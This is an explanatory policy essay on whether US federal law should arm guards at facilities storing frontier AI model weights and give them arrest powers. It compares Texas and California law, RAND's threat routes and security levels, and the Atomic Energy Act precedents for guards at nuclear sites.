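# A Federal Statute to Arm Guards of Frontier AI Model Weights and Give Them Arrest Powers

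## What can a private guard at an AI facility lawfully do today?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to produce its output. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without repeating the training. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so a rival company or a foreign government has good reason to want its weights. In the United States the developers are mostly private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights on their own machines or on machines rented from cloud providers. A computer has to load the weights before it can answer a user's question, so there are copies in the data centres that serve customers as well as in those used for training. A weight-holding facility is any building where someone stores or runs a usable copy of a frontier model's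 weights.

Most of these buildings are private property, and their guards work for the owner or a contractor. One contractor, Salute, serves 80 percent of data-centre operators worldwide and offers guards from the start of construction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). The owners, many of them large technology companies, decide how much physical protection they want, and some have bought robot dogs. Former officials, lawyers and people in the industry told Bloomberg Government that companies should perhaps bring security at data centres closer to the level at nuclear plants.

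Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act lets guards at Department of Energy sites carry firearms and make arrests, and section 161A lets guards at privately owned nuclear facilities, with federal approval, have weapons that other laws forbid. A comparable statute for facilities that hold model weights would have to start from what their guards can already do, which depends almost entirely on state law.

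Carrying a weapon, arresting someone and using force are separate powers, though people often treat them as one. Carrying a weapon depends on licensing. Arresting someone means taking that person into custody to answer for a crime, and a private guard generally has the same power to do this as any passer-by. The law of self-defence and defence of property determines when a guard may use force, including by shooting. A guard can have one of these powers without the others. For example, an unarmed guard may arrest a burglar, and a gun permit does not give its holder the right to fire.

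Texas and California are useful examples. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their head offices in California, while Texas has the data-centre campuses. In *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them*, written for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Tutor and Beaver (2025) reported that Stargate, the $500 billion private data-centre venture President Trump announced in January 2025, had secured funding for 20 new data centres in Texas.

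### Carrying a weapon

In Texas a guard needs a "security officer commission" to carry a gun at work. Most adults in the state have been able to carry a handgun without a permit since 2021, but this does not apply to guards on duty, according to *Private Security Licensees and Carrying a Handgun* (2021) by the Texas Department of Public Safety, which licenses guards. Chapter 1702 of the Texas Legislature's *Occupations Code* sets the conditions for a commission. The employer applies, and the guard must complete a course of at least 30 hours, of which 10 to 15 cover handguns, the law on weapons and deadly force, self-defence tactics and how to settle a dispute without violence. The guard must also pass a written test and a shooting test, and take the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a standard psychological questionnaire. Convictions, addiction and a range of psychiatric diagnoses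 can disqualify a guard. On duty, the guard must wear a distinctive uniform and keep the gun in plain view.

It makes little difference whether the guard is a contractor or an employee of the AI company. The Texas licensing chapter normally exempts a firm's own employees, but *Tex. Occ. Code Section 1702.323* (Public.Law) applies it to them once they carry a firearm. The company's security department must also register with the state. Contractors have one further requirement, which is to insure against injuries for at least $100,000 per occurrence and $200,000 in total. That is not much cover for a shooting.

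The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Carrying of Rifles by Commissioned Security or Personal Protection Officers* (2023) lists semi-automatic handguns, revolvers and shotguns as the weapons the licence covers. Only a licensed or honourably retired Texas peace officer (usually a police officer) may have access to a rifle while working as a guard. A company that wants rifles at a Texas site therefore has to recruit such officers. Without them, its guards would be at a clear disadvantage against a team of attackers with rifles. Federal law has also barred private buyers from acquiring newly made machine guns since 1986.

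In California, a contractor's armed guard must carry both a guard registration card and a firearm card under section 7583.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reprinted in LegalFina's *Section § 7583*. The state's training requirement also covers armed guards who work directly for any "other lawful business," according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7583.5*, so an AI company cannot avoid it by hiring its own guards.

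The *Firearms Permit Fact Sheet* from California's Bureau of Security and Investigative Services sets out the terms for an armed guard's permit. An applicant must be at least 21, be a citizen or permanent resident, and have no disqualifying record in checks by the FBI and the California Department of Justice. A registered guard must also pass an assessment of his judgment, restraint and self-control. The permit lasts two years. To renew it, he must qualify on the range four times, each time after a two-hour refresher on force and de-escalation. He may carry only the calibres listed on his permit card, and he must carry the gun exposed. A contractor must report to the state within seven business days whenever one of its guards fires a gun or uses physical force on someone.

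California in effect retests its armed guards repeatedly, while Texas puts more weight on the first course. Neither state's licence depends on what the guard protects, so a guard at a jewellery shop takes the same tests as a guard at a building that stores frontier model weights.

### Making an arrest

A private guard makes arrests as an ordinary citizen. In Texas, article 14.01(a) of the *Code of Criminal Procedure* lets any person arrest, without a warrant, someone they see commit a felony or an "offense against the public peace". A defence lawyer told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that Texas courts take the second phrase to mean conduct that threatens continuing violence or harm.

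If a man climbs the fence of a Texas data centre and walks quietly towards the building, a guard who sees him probably cannot arrest him, because such a trespass is ordinarily a misdemeanour and the man is not threatening anyone. In 2007 a Texas legislator, Haggerty, proposed in *H.B. No. 924* to add criminal trespass to the offences for which article 14.01 allows a private arrest, but the article still does not include it. The guard may use reasonable force to end the trespass. He may also confine the man, but only until he knows that he can safely release him. If the intruder forces a door to steal something, he commits burglary, a felony, and a guard who sees it may arrest him.

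Suppose the security desk discovers that an engineer copied the weights an hour ago and is now walking to her car. The guard did not see the copying, so he cannot arrest her under article 14.01. Article 18.16 of the same Texas code has a separate rule for theft. It allows anyone with reasonable grounds to openly seize stolen personal property, together with the suspect, and hand both over to the authorities without delay. The rule clearly covers a stolen server, but it is much less certain that a copied file on the engineer's own drive counts as stolen personal property, and a guard in a car park would struggle to settle that question.

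The California rule, section 837 of the Penal Code, is wider. A private person may arrest for any public offence committed or attempted in his presence, including a misdemeanour, so a guard may arrest the man inside the fence. He may also arrest for a felony he did not see, provided that the felony really happened and he has reasonable cause to suspect the person he arrests. If a guard stops the engineer on a false alarm, the arrest is unlawful and she can sue him for false imprisonment, whereas a police officer who makes a mistaken arrest on good grounds has acted lawfully. Public employment does not by itself give a guard wider arrest powers. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *4-04/055.00 Detentions and Arrests / Use of Force* classes the department's own security officers as private persons under section 837.

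The *Citizens' Civil Liberties Act*, a 2023 Texas bill, would have taken the arrest power away from the general public and left it with licensed security officers on duty. It did not become law, so under the current article 14.01 a commissioned guard has the same arrest power as any other member of the public.

### Using force

Chapter 9 of the Texas *Penal Code* sets permissive rules for using force. A guard may use deadly force when he reasonably believes it is immediately necessary to protect himself or someone else from unlawful deadly force, or to prevent certain violent crimes, such as murder and robbery. The law presumes this belief was reasonable if the other person was forcing his way into the guard's occupied workplace. The guard does not have to retreat first. Drawing a gun to make an intruder stop does not count as deadly force if the guard intends only to make him fear that deadly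 force will be used.

Texas, unusually, also allows deadly force to protect property. Under section 9.42 a person may use it to protect "land or tangible, movable property" against arson, burglary or robbery at any hour, and against theft or criminal mischief at night. The person must also reasonably believe either that nothing else would protect or recover the property, or that lesser force would expose someone to a substantial risk of death or serious injury. Section 9.43 extends the right to another person's property when the owner has asked for protection or the defender has a legal duty to provide it, and a guard meets both conditions. Spiller's *H.B. No. 3553* proposed in 2025 to remove the words about night-time, but they were still in the code in August 2026.

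These sections apply far more clearly to a break-in than to the quiet copying of files. An intruder who forces his way into a data hall at noon to take a storage drive is committing burglary, and a guard who shoots him has at least an argument under section 9.42. An engineer with a valid badge who copies the weights at noon has not broken in or hurt anyone, and the original file remains in place. Section 9.42 covers theft only at night, and even then the guard would have to persuade a court that he fired to protect tangible, movable property, when what the company lost was control over information. The guard could physically stop the engineer but would be wise to go no further.

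Guards also cannot let a machine decide when to use deadly force. Section 9.44 allows them to use a device to protect property only if it is not designed to cause death or serious injury and is not known to create a substantial risk of either. This rules out an automatic gun at the door of a server room.

California's statute looks almost as permissive on paper, but the state's Supreme Court has read it narrowly. Section 197 of the Penal Code makes a killing justifiable in defence of property against someone who plainly intends a felony by violence or surprise. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the court upheld the assault conviction of a man who had rigged a pistol to fire at whoever opened his garage, and had hit a teenage boy in the face. It held that a burglary that gives no reasonable fear of death or serious injury does not justify deadly force. A guard in San Francisco may therefore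 use reasonable, non-deadly force against someone who is trying to seize a server by force, but may not shoot only to save the weights.

In both states these rules are a defence that a guard raises after the event, and the local prosecutor decides whether to charge him. In Texas, section 83.001 of the Civil Practice and Remedies Code also makes a guard immune from civil liability for injury or death caused by force that was justified under chapter 9. An injured intruder can still sue, and the guard then has to show that the force was justified. The justification does not protect the guard from prosecution if he recklessly injures a bystander.

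### Federal law

In mid-September 2026, no federal statute for arming guards at privately owned AI sites appears to have been in force, and no bill to create one had made the news. The data-centre bills in the news concerned other things. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which won a 417–3 vote, is about who pays for power grid upgrades (Hale, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*, 18 September 2026). In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing data-centre construction until national safeguards exist for workers, consumers and the environment (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Press coverage is an imperfect guide to what Congress is considering, and it could easily miss a clause deep in an annual defence bill.

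The closest federal law in force is the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act, which Congress passed as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2024. It directs the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal property, to set minimum standards for new federal data centres, including protection against physical intrusion, but it gives guards no powers. Tutor and Beaver complained in 2025 that, without federal requirements, protecting projects like Stargate from some critical threats was up to the developers. They were concerned with electromagnetic attack, but guarding is also left to developers. Little had changed by April 2026, when experts urged a House subcommittee to do more about attacks on data centres. Bloomberg Government found no sign at the time that the Trump administration wanted new security rules for data centres.

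A federal statute could change five things:

1. The weapons. Congress could let guards carry rifles or heavier arms whatever the state's licensing rules.
2. The arrest power. Guards could arrest for listed federal crimes on reasonable grounds, including crimes that they did not see, without becoming liable for an honest mistake.
3. The rule on force. Congress could settle whether a guard may ever shoot to stop the theft of weights when no one's life is in immediate danger.
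4. Uniform standards. A company with sites in Texas and California now trains and licenses its guards under two different systems, and would need a new one for each further state.
5. Protection from state prosecution. A guard who followed federal rules could have a federal answer to a county prosecutor's charge. Some states have already passed laws of their own on the use of force by nuclear guards.

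## Which attacks on model weights could armed guards stop?

Arming guards and widening their powers is worthwhile only if it would stop attacks that locks, software and today's guards would not. Most ways of stealing weights never bring the thief near a guard. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, lists 38 of them and follows interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Seven involve physical access to the hardware, and only two of those, "armed break-in" and "military takeover", involve armed attackers. The other 31 mostly work through software, suppliers or people who already have access. The list covers only theft, so sabotage and drone strikes are additional threats.

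### The routes to the weights

Armed guards cannot stop a hacker who breaks in over the internet, possibly from another continent. He can exploit a software flaw or log in with a stolen password, then copy the weights from the servers that hold them. Guards also cannot stop distillation, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers to imitate it.

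An employee may steal weights for money, out of conviction or under threat. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide who he works for and invent a cause that suits the employee's views, so she may never learn that she is helping a foreign state. Guards can help if she has to carry the weights out, but they can do very little if she sends the files from her desk. Even unarmed guards can search bags, keep phones and drives out of the server room, and make sure that nobody goes in alone. Guards lack the authority to hold someone on suspicion, so an engineer who copied the weights an hour ago can keep walking to her car. Guards are also insiders, with keys and a reason to be in the building at night.

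An outsider can slip in and steal the drives or plant a device on the servers. If an AI company encrypts its drives, a thief can't read them without the key. But RAND warns that encryption is not enough against someone who has had physical access to the machine, because he can plant a device that captures the key when an authorised user next logs in. Thieves posing as overnight cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London fitted the computers with devices that recorded keystrokes, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Guards can therefore help by keeping strangers away from the servers. These intruders depend on not being noticed, so an unarmed guard who checks badges carefully will stop many of them.

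Weapons matter most in an armed raid. RAND describes trained agents who might drug the guards or use violence, and whom a badge check would not stop. A raid is expensive and risky for whoever orders it, since the guards or police may capture the raiders, whose training and equipment can reveal who sent them. Armed guards can deter a small team, delay it until the police arrive, or beat it, but they can do little against an army. RAND thought a military takeover would not be difficult for a state, though it would be very expensive and probably provoke retaliation.

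Saboteurs want to destroy the weights or put the building out of action. An armed guard can stop someone carrying a bomb towards the generators, but not a hacker who turns off the cooling. Marx (2025) reported in *Dateline Ashburn* that the security firm Phobos Group used a default login to get into cooling units from a popular supplier. A real intruder could have changed the temperature settings. A company that stores a second copy of the weights elsewhere loses time and money to sabotage but keeps the model, though thieves could target that copy too.

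Drones are the hardest attack for a guard with a rifle to stop. They are small and fast, and he may have only seconds to react. Firing may also be illegal, because aviation law generally forbids anyone to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article in Ukrainian translation). A statute that dealt only with firearms and arrests would leave that ban in place.

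### How long does it take to steal a model?

A model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. That is a modest example, as RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models were terabytes in size. The file would fit on a drive small enough for a shirt pocket. Copying it to a fast portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second would take about 17 minutes.

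Sending the file over a network takes longer. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, and a one-gigabit link carries one billion bits a second, so the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or 2 hours 13 minutes. Network overhead of about 5 percent brings it to 2 hours 20 minutes. A ten-gigabit link would take 14 minutes.

A company can make these times much longer with hardware that caps how fast data can leave the system storing the weights, which RAND recommends for stronger protection. With a cap of one megabit a second, the same transfer would take about 93 days, giving the security team a fair chance of noticing it. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they would barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm it and be ineffective. A cap does not stop a thief from carrying out the drive that holds the weights.

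Stealing special nuclear material, the plutonium and enriched uranium from which nuclear weapons can be made, is a different sort of crime because the thief has to carry a physical thing past the fences and guards. An inventory will show that the material is missing. If the police catch him on the road with all of it, the site gets it back and the theft has failed.

Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place and may be gone before anyone notices the theft. If he has already sent the file abroad, arresting him does not get it back. A guard at a nuclear site who arrives late can still chase the thief, but a guard at an AI site has to arrive before the first upload. The guard may also be at the wrong building, because the same weights can be in a dozen data centres and the thief can choose the one with the worst security.

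The nuclear comparison fits an armed raid better. Raiders have to get in, find the right machines and carry something out, and guards can interrupt them at each stage, as they could at a nuclear site.

### What security standards ask of guards

RAND also set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should hold off. Each level includes the measures of the ones below it. In 2024 the physical measures at the data centre were as follows:

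- SL1, against amateurs: the ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre.
- SL2, against professional hackers who make a moderate effort: guards, entry for authorised people only, and a log of visitors.
- SL3, against criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and insiders: guards or locks at all times, frequent searches for intruders and routine searches for hidden devices.
- SL4, against most operations by the leading state-backed groups: more guards and electronic surveillance, a meticulous record of who enters, and a ban on devices near the weights.
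- SL5, against the top-priority operations of the most capable states: a further significant increase in guarding, supervision of everyone who enters, and rigorous inspection of devices.

RAND's overview of the levels does not specify whether the guards should carry guns. At SL3, which is meant to hold off well-resourced terrorist organisations, a locked door can replace a guard. The experts disagreed much more about physical attacks than about ordinary hacking, so the exact level assigned to each measure should not carry much weight. RAND thought no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

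At most companies, other defences may still be weaker than the guards. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was a personal estimate, as the companies do not publish the information.

More recent work focuses on the top level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bases its physical requirements on the US government's rules for the secure rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings designed from scratch to run models at SL5, with restricted physical access and links that carry data in only one direction. The design is too restrictive for general use, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Both documents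 rely far more on walls, hardware and procedures than on armed guards.

The federal government's technical work has barely begun to cover physical security. On 27 July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until 25 September. The draft responds to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. It divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and covers 14 groups of threats and challenges, including malicious prompts, tampered hardware and attacks on firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine. It recommends close monitoring, repeated checks on every user and device, and human approval for critical actions.

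None of the 14 groups covers break-ins at the building. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems and the staff to what they call a "correlative initiative". They mention physical security only in passing, for example when they refer to tampering with shared equipment. They discuss insiders and warn that a thief can extract large amounts of data quickly. They also count autonomous AI agents, which a guard at a gate cannot search, as insiders.

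The missing half could matter more to guards than the draft does. A NIST workshop on AI data centres listed physical and personnel security among its topics. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contracts have required compliance with earlier NIST publications. If NIST published guidance on perimeters and guards and federal contracts required it, that guidance could set a standard for AI sites without a new act of Congress, but it could not give guards the power to arrest anyone.

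### The record of physical attacks

The best-documented attacks on data centres in 2026 came from the air. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said the sites supported enemy intelligence. The strikes damaged equipment, cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Mint's *Decoded* reported that in September Amazon still could not restore data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups.

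Guards with rifles would have made no difference. Filip Staněk, an architect at the Czech national supercomputing centre, said in ČT24's *Datacentra poprvé čelí fyzickým útokům. Nemají ochranu, Írán vyvíjí tlak, říká expert* that the sites had protection against thieves and civilian attackers but not against a coordinated military attack. The company that runs most of the Emirates' data centres responded by working with the army on Patriot missile defence. Iran later hit the Bahrain site again. By then Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf, according to 聯合新聞網's *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險*, which cited CNN.

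The war in Ukraine has produced similar cases. On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. The staff were in a shelter elsewhere, and only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reported that several modules of the Kaluga data centre were out of operation. Another, in Sasovo, stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* said it was unclear whether the plant or the data centre was the target. Ukrainian troops do shoot down slow drones with machine guns, but that is wartime air defence by soldiers, which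 is a very different job from guarding a gate.

RAND cites two cases of attackers physically breaking into data centres. In Chicago, they incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment worth thousands of dollars, in the fourth break-in at that data centre in two years. More guards, or armed ones, could well have prevented it, and they would not have needed rifles or federal powers. In Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Private guards could not reasonably have fought their own country's army.

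Marx found in September 2025 that the immediate risks in Ashburn, Virginia, home to the world's densest cluster of data centres, were much less dramatic than the headlines suggested. Break-ins, tampering and tricks played on staff were persistent problems, while operators prepared for terrorism as one of the rarest. There has been at least one serious plot. In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in Ashburn, after he collected what he thought were explosives from an undercover FBI employee. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Armed guards might have stopped him had he reached the site.

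The attackers in all these cases wanted equipment, control or destruction. The known leaks of important models seem instead to have come from people with legitimate access to the files, who did not have to get past a guard. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

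### Do these threats justify new powers?

The case for new powers rests mostly on attacks that have not happened yet. RAND suggested that if frontier models become strategically important, foreign armies might attack them, as Russia attacked a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Better cyber defences would also make physical attacks relatively more attractive, and RAND warns that strong cyber security does not make up for weak physical security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also says that physical attacks become more relevant when the adversary is a state. If raiders can copy a model in 17 minutes, the police may well arrive too late, and the guards would have to hold out on their own, which in Texas would mean using handguns and shotguns.

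However, a foreign government that can hack a company or bribe an engineer has little reason to send gunmen into Virginia or Texas. A raid would immediately alert the company to the theft, and it could start a war. Encryption, limits on data transfers and stronger doors protect against raiders as well as other thieves, without the risk of guards shooting bystanders. If raiders need an hour to get through the walls, a police response may be enough. Ordinary armed guards can already deal with burglars and vandals. Federal guards with rifles could not stop missiles, and although some experts want governments to label data centres critical infrastructure so that air defences will cover them, the armed forces would provide those defences.

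On this evidence, the case for giving guards rifles is weak at most facilities that hold model weights today. Rifles become reasonable at the few sites that have already made hacking and bribery very hard, because a state that still wanted the weights might then consider force. A company trying to reach SL4 or SL5 would be in that position. Since it would be planning for attacks by the world's best intelligence services, it would make sense to arm its guards for that threat rather than for burglars.

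The case for a wider arrest power is stronger, and it does not depend on the threat of a foreign raid. Employees with access to the weights are already a threat, and a faster police response would help only if a guard could lawfully hold the suspect until officers arrived. Whether the guard may ever shoot the suspect is a separate and much harder question.

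## What powers have federal statutes given to guards at nuclear sites?

Congress has already given some private guards a wider arrest power than guards at AI companies have, but only where they protect federal property. Section 161k gives that power to guards at Department of Energy (DOE) sites, such as the nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, even if they work for a contractor. Section 161A, which Congress added in 2005 for facilities licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), such as power reactors, gives guards no arrest power. The NRC had asked for both that power and heavier weapons in 2001.

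### Section 161k, clause by clause

In the U.S. Code, section 161k is one paragraph in a long list of powers that Congress gave to "the Commission", meaning the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress abolished that agency in 1974. DOE now has its weapons sites, and the NRC took over its licensing work.

The paragraph lets the agency arm its own officers and employees when it thinks this necessary "in the interest of the common defense and security". The agency may also arm the employees of contractors and subcontractors "at any tier", including guards who work for a security firm that the site's operator has hired.

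Contractors' guards must also be protecting "property under the jurisdiction of the United States" that is at a facility the government owns or has under contract, or on its way to or from one. This rules out an ordinary commercial data centre. If DOE kept a copy of a company's model on its own servers at a national laboratory, the guards there would be protecting federal property and section 161k could cover them, but it could not cover guards protecting the same weights at the company's own data centre.

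While on duty, anyone the agency has armed under section 161k may arrest without a warrant for any federal offence that he sees. He may also arrest for a federal felony that he did not see if he has "reasonable ground to believe" that the person has committed it or is committing it. Suppose a radiation alarm sounds as a technician leaves a plutonium vault, and the guard has good reason to think that she is carrying plutonium out. He may arrest her because unauthorised possession of plutonium is a federal felony. The arrest would be lawful even if the alarm turned out to be faulty, as long as his grounds were reasonable, whereas a private guard in California would not have this protection.

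Congress limited this power by place and by subject. A contractor's guard may arrest only someone who is still in the area of the offence or in direct flight from it, so he could arrest the technician in the car park but not at her home the next morning. This limit does not apply to DOE employees. Both may make arrests only to enforce the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act or laws about federal property in the custody of DOE, the NRC or their contractors. A guard who sees a drug deal at the gate therefore cannot arrest the dealer under section 161k. State law might still let him do so, because section 161k adds to any other arrest power he has.

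Section 161k requires the Secretary of Energy to issue guidelines with the Attorney General's approval. Congress left much to DOE's rules. The section does not set minimum training hours, list the permitted weapons or cover when a guard may shoot. DOE has since written its own list of arrestable offences and a rule on deadly force.

### The same pattern at NASA and the oil reserve

Congress used a similar design for two other kinds of federal site. NASA has been able to arm its contractors' guards since 1958, according to the source notes in the U.S. Code, but those guards had no arrest statute of their own until 1988. *Public Law 100-531* (1988) gave guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, the power to carry guns and make arrests.

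| | DOE nuclear sites (section 161k) | NASA (51 U.S.C. 20133 and 20134) | Strategic Petroleum Reserve (42 U.S.C. 7270a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may carry a gun | DOE employees, and employees of contractors and subcontractors at any tier | NASA officers and employees, and employees of contractors and subcontractors | DOE employees, and employees of contractors and subcontractors at any tier, if the Secretary designates them and they qualify with firearms |
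| What a contractor's guard must be protecting | Property under US jurisdiction, at a facility that the government owns or has under contract, or in transit to or from one | Property that the government owns, at a facility that it owns or has under contract | The reserve, its storage or related facilities, or people there |
| Arrest for an offence he sees | Any federal offence | Any federal offence | Any federal offence |
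| Arrest for a felony he did not see | On reasonable grounds. A contractor's guard may arrest only in the area of the offence or in direct flight from it | On reasonable grounds | On reasonable grounds, if the suspect is in the immediate area or fleeing from it |
| Limit on the arrest power | Only to enforce laws on federal property or the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act | Only while guarding property that the government owns, leases or controls, at NASA's own or contracted facilities | Only while protecting the reserve or people there |
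| Attorney General's part | Approves the guidelines | Approves the regulations | Must concur in the guidelines |

All three statutes depend on federal property or a federal contract. The government owns the oil and the spacecraft, and the guards work for a federal agency or one of its contractors. Congress therefore did not need to decide which private businesses deserved armed protection.

The oil reserve law lets guards arrest only for offences against the United States, and simple trespass is usually a state matter. Congress therefore also let DOE write rules on entering the reserve and bringing in weapons or explosives, and made it a federal misdemeanour to break them wilfully, with up to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. If Congress copied only the arrest clause, a guard at an AI site in Texas could not arrest a man who had merely climbed the fence, because he would not have committed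 a federal offence.

DOE's first proposal for the reserve did not make clear whether it covered subcontractors. GAO's *Oil Reserves*, a review by Congress's audit office, recommended making this explicit, and Congress did so by including subcontractors "at any tier". The same question would arise if an AI company rented space from a cloud provider that hired a guarding firm.

### Why private plants went without a statute

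Private reactors and fuel plants have no such link to federal property. For years their regulator saw no need for a special law, but the industry disagreed.

When Congress created the NRC in 1974, it told the agency to study whether it should have its own security agency with federal guards. The resulting Security Agency Study found that guards employed by licensees (companies holding NRC licences) could be as effective as federal forces if the companies trained and equipped them properly. DOE, which used both public and private guards, told Congress much the same in March 1978. The study also reported that private guards at a typical reactor or fuel plant carried only .38 calibre revolvers, though they could fetch shotguns.

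In August 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its proposed rules for sites with large quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Companies objected that the rules could require guards to use deadly force in ways that state law forbade. They wanted Congress to pass a statute, and some wanted the government to provide the guards. The NRC later sent its replies to the industry as an attachment to a letter (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1980).

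The NRC argued that armed private guards were already common in banks, airports, railways and large shopping centres. State law generally did not require them to retreat from a threat while doing their job, and it let them shoot to save a life. The proposed rule required little more. A plant would have to instruct its guards to prevent or impede theft and sabotage, but each guard would decide for himself whether to use force, and was to use only as much as the intruder used against him. If the intruder used none, the guard did not have to use any. Stealing nuclear material was already a federal crime, with up to ten years in prison, or life if the thief meant to injure the United States. The NRC concluded that no new law was necessary.

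The NRC also rejected heavier weapons. Federal and state laws prevented private guards from having machine guns, while DOE's guards could have them. The NRC thought the extra firepower would add too little to a plant's overall protection to justify changing this. If a company believed part of the rule was illegal in its state, it could ask for an exemption and strengthen its defences in some other way. In response to a complaint that it was creating private "SWAT teams", the NRC said its rules required plants only to prevent theft and protect against sabotage, not to arrest criminals or defeat an attacking force.

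The study was less reassuring than the NRC's use of it suggests. It recommended clarifying the law on deadly force, which it said would be as easy to do for private guards as for federal ones. It expressed doubt that a guard could lawfully shoot apparently unarmed people suspected only of having plutonium without permission. A guard would face much the same problem with an engineer walking out with copied weights. The study also said that the NRC could not order plants to use weapons that state law prohibited, so any move to greater firepower would need legislation.

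The industry tried again in February 1980. Carl Walske, president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, asked the NRC to support a federal law that would let guards carry out the rules on deadly force and would settle when they could pursue, hold and search suspects. He also asked for laws on sabotage, trespass, criminal record checks and the secrecy of security plans. John Ahearne, the NRC's chairman, replied on 12 June. He wrote that Congress seemed close to acting in most of these areas, but that the need to give guards more legal protection had "not been clearly established". He was wary of a federal trespass law because trespass had traditionally been a matter for the states. He said the NRC would want further study, and careful drafting that intruded on the states as little as possible, before it could support one.

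In 1980 the NRC thought the need to protect guards from state prosecution for what they did on duty was unproven, but by 1989 at the latest it had changed its mind. In a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 29 November 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) complained that three of its security proposals had been before Congress for at least 12 years, and that it had sent them again every two years. One would have let guards at private facilities carry and use firearms to protect important property. Richard Meserve, then the chairman, explained that the aim was to give guards some protection from state prosecution.

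The other two proposals would have made it a federal crime to bring unauthorised weapons into a licensed plant and widened the federal law on sabotage. The Senate passed all three proposals twice in 1999 and 2000. The House committee approved them too, but the full House never voted on them. They seem to have failed more because Congress had other business than because of strong opposition.

### What the NRC asked for in 2001

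The attacks of 11 September 2001 strengthened the NRC's argument. On 28 September it made a new request to Congress, to let plant guards use weapons comparable to those of DOE's guards. In 1978 it had thought automatic weapons unnecessary. Plants must be able to withstand the design basis threat, the NRC's description of the attackers their guards should expect to fight, but some state laws barred private guards from using many of the weapons that would help.

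The NRC's draft of 29 November would have extended section 161k to private plants. It added the guards of NRC licensees to the sentence that covers DOE's contractors, as long as they protected a facility that the NRC had designated or property "of significance to the common defense and security". These guards would have had the same arrest power as DOE's contractors, limited to the area of the offence and direct flight from it. The list of laws they could enforce would have grown to include those that applied to designated private facilities. A further paragraph would have let trained guards carry whatever weapons the NRC required, whether or not they were law enforcement officers.

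Meserve told the committee that the weapons text addressed all the Justice Department's comments. The White House budget office did not object to sending it to Congress. So at that point the administration was willing to let the NRC propose giving private guards both heavier weapons and a federal arrest power.

### Federal employees or private guards?

On the day Meserve sent the letter, Senators Harry Reid, Hillary Clinton, Joseph Lieberman, James Jeffords and Robert Torricelli introduced S. 1746, which would have replaced the private guards with a federal force. The bill would have made more than 5,000 guards federal employees, according to Government Executive's *NRC holds firm on keeping nuclear security forces private* (2002). Government Executive's *Nuclear agency opposes federalizing security workers* (2001) reported that the NRC would have run security at 103 sites, with plant operators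 and the federal budget sharing the cost.

The NRC "strongly" opposed the bill. At a Senate hearing in June 2002, Meserve argued that the private guards were well trained and tightly regulated, and that there had been no failures in plant security to justify a federal force. He contrasted this with the situation at airports. The Los Angeles Times' *Parties Differ Sharply on Safety of Nuclear Plants* reports that Clinton responded to the general optimism by noting that 20 million people lived near the Indian Point plant in New York. The industry and the NRC preferred S. 1586, a bill by the Republican senators Bob Smith and James Inhofe that would let private guards carry guns at all nuclear plants.

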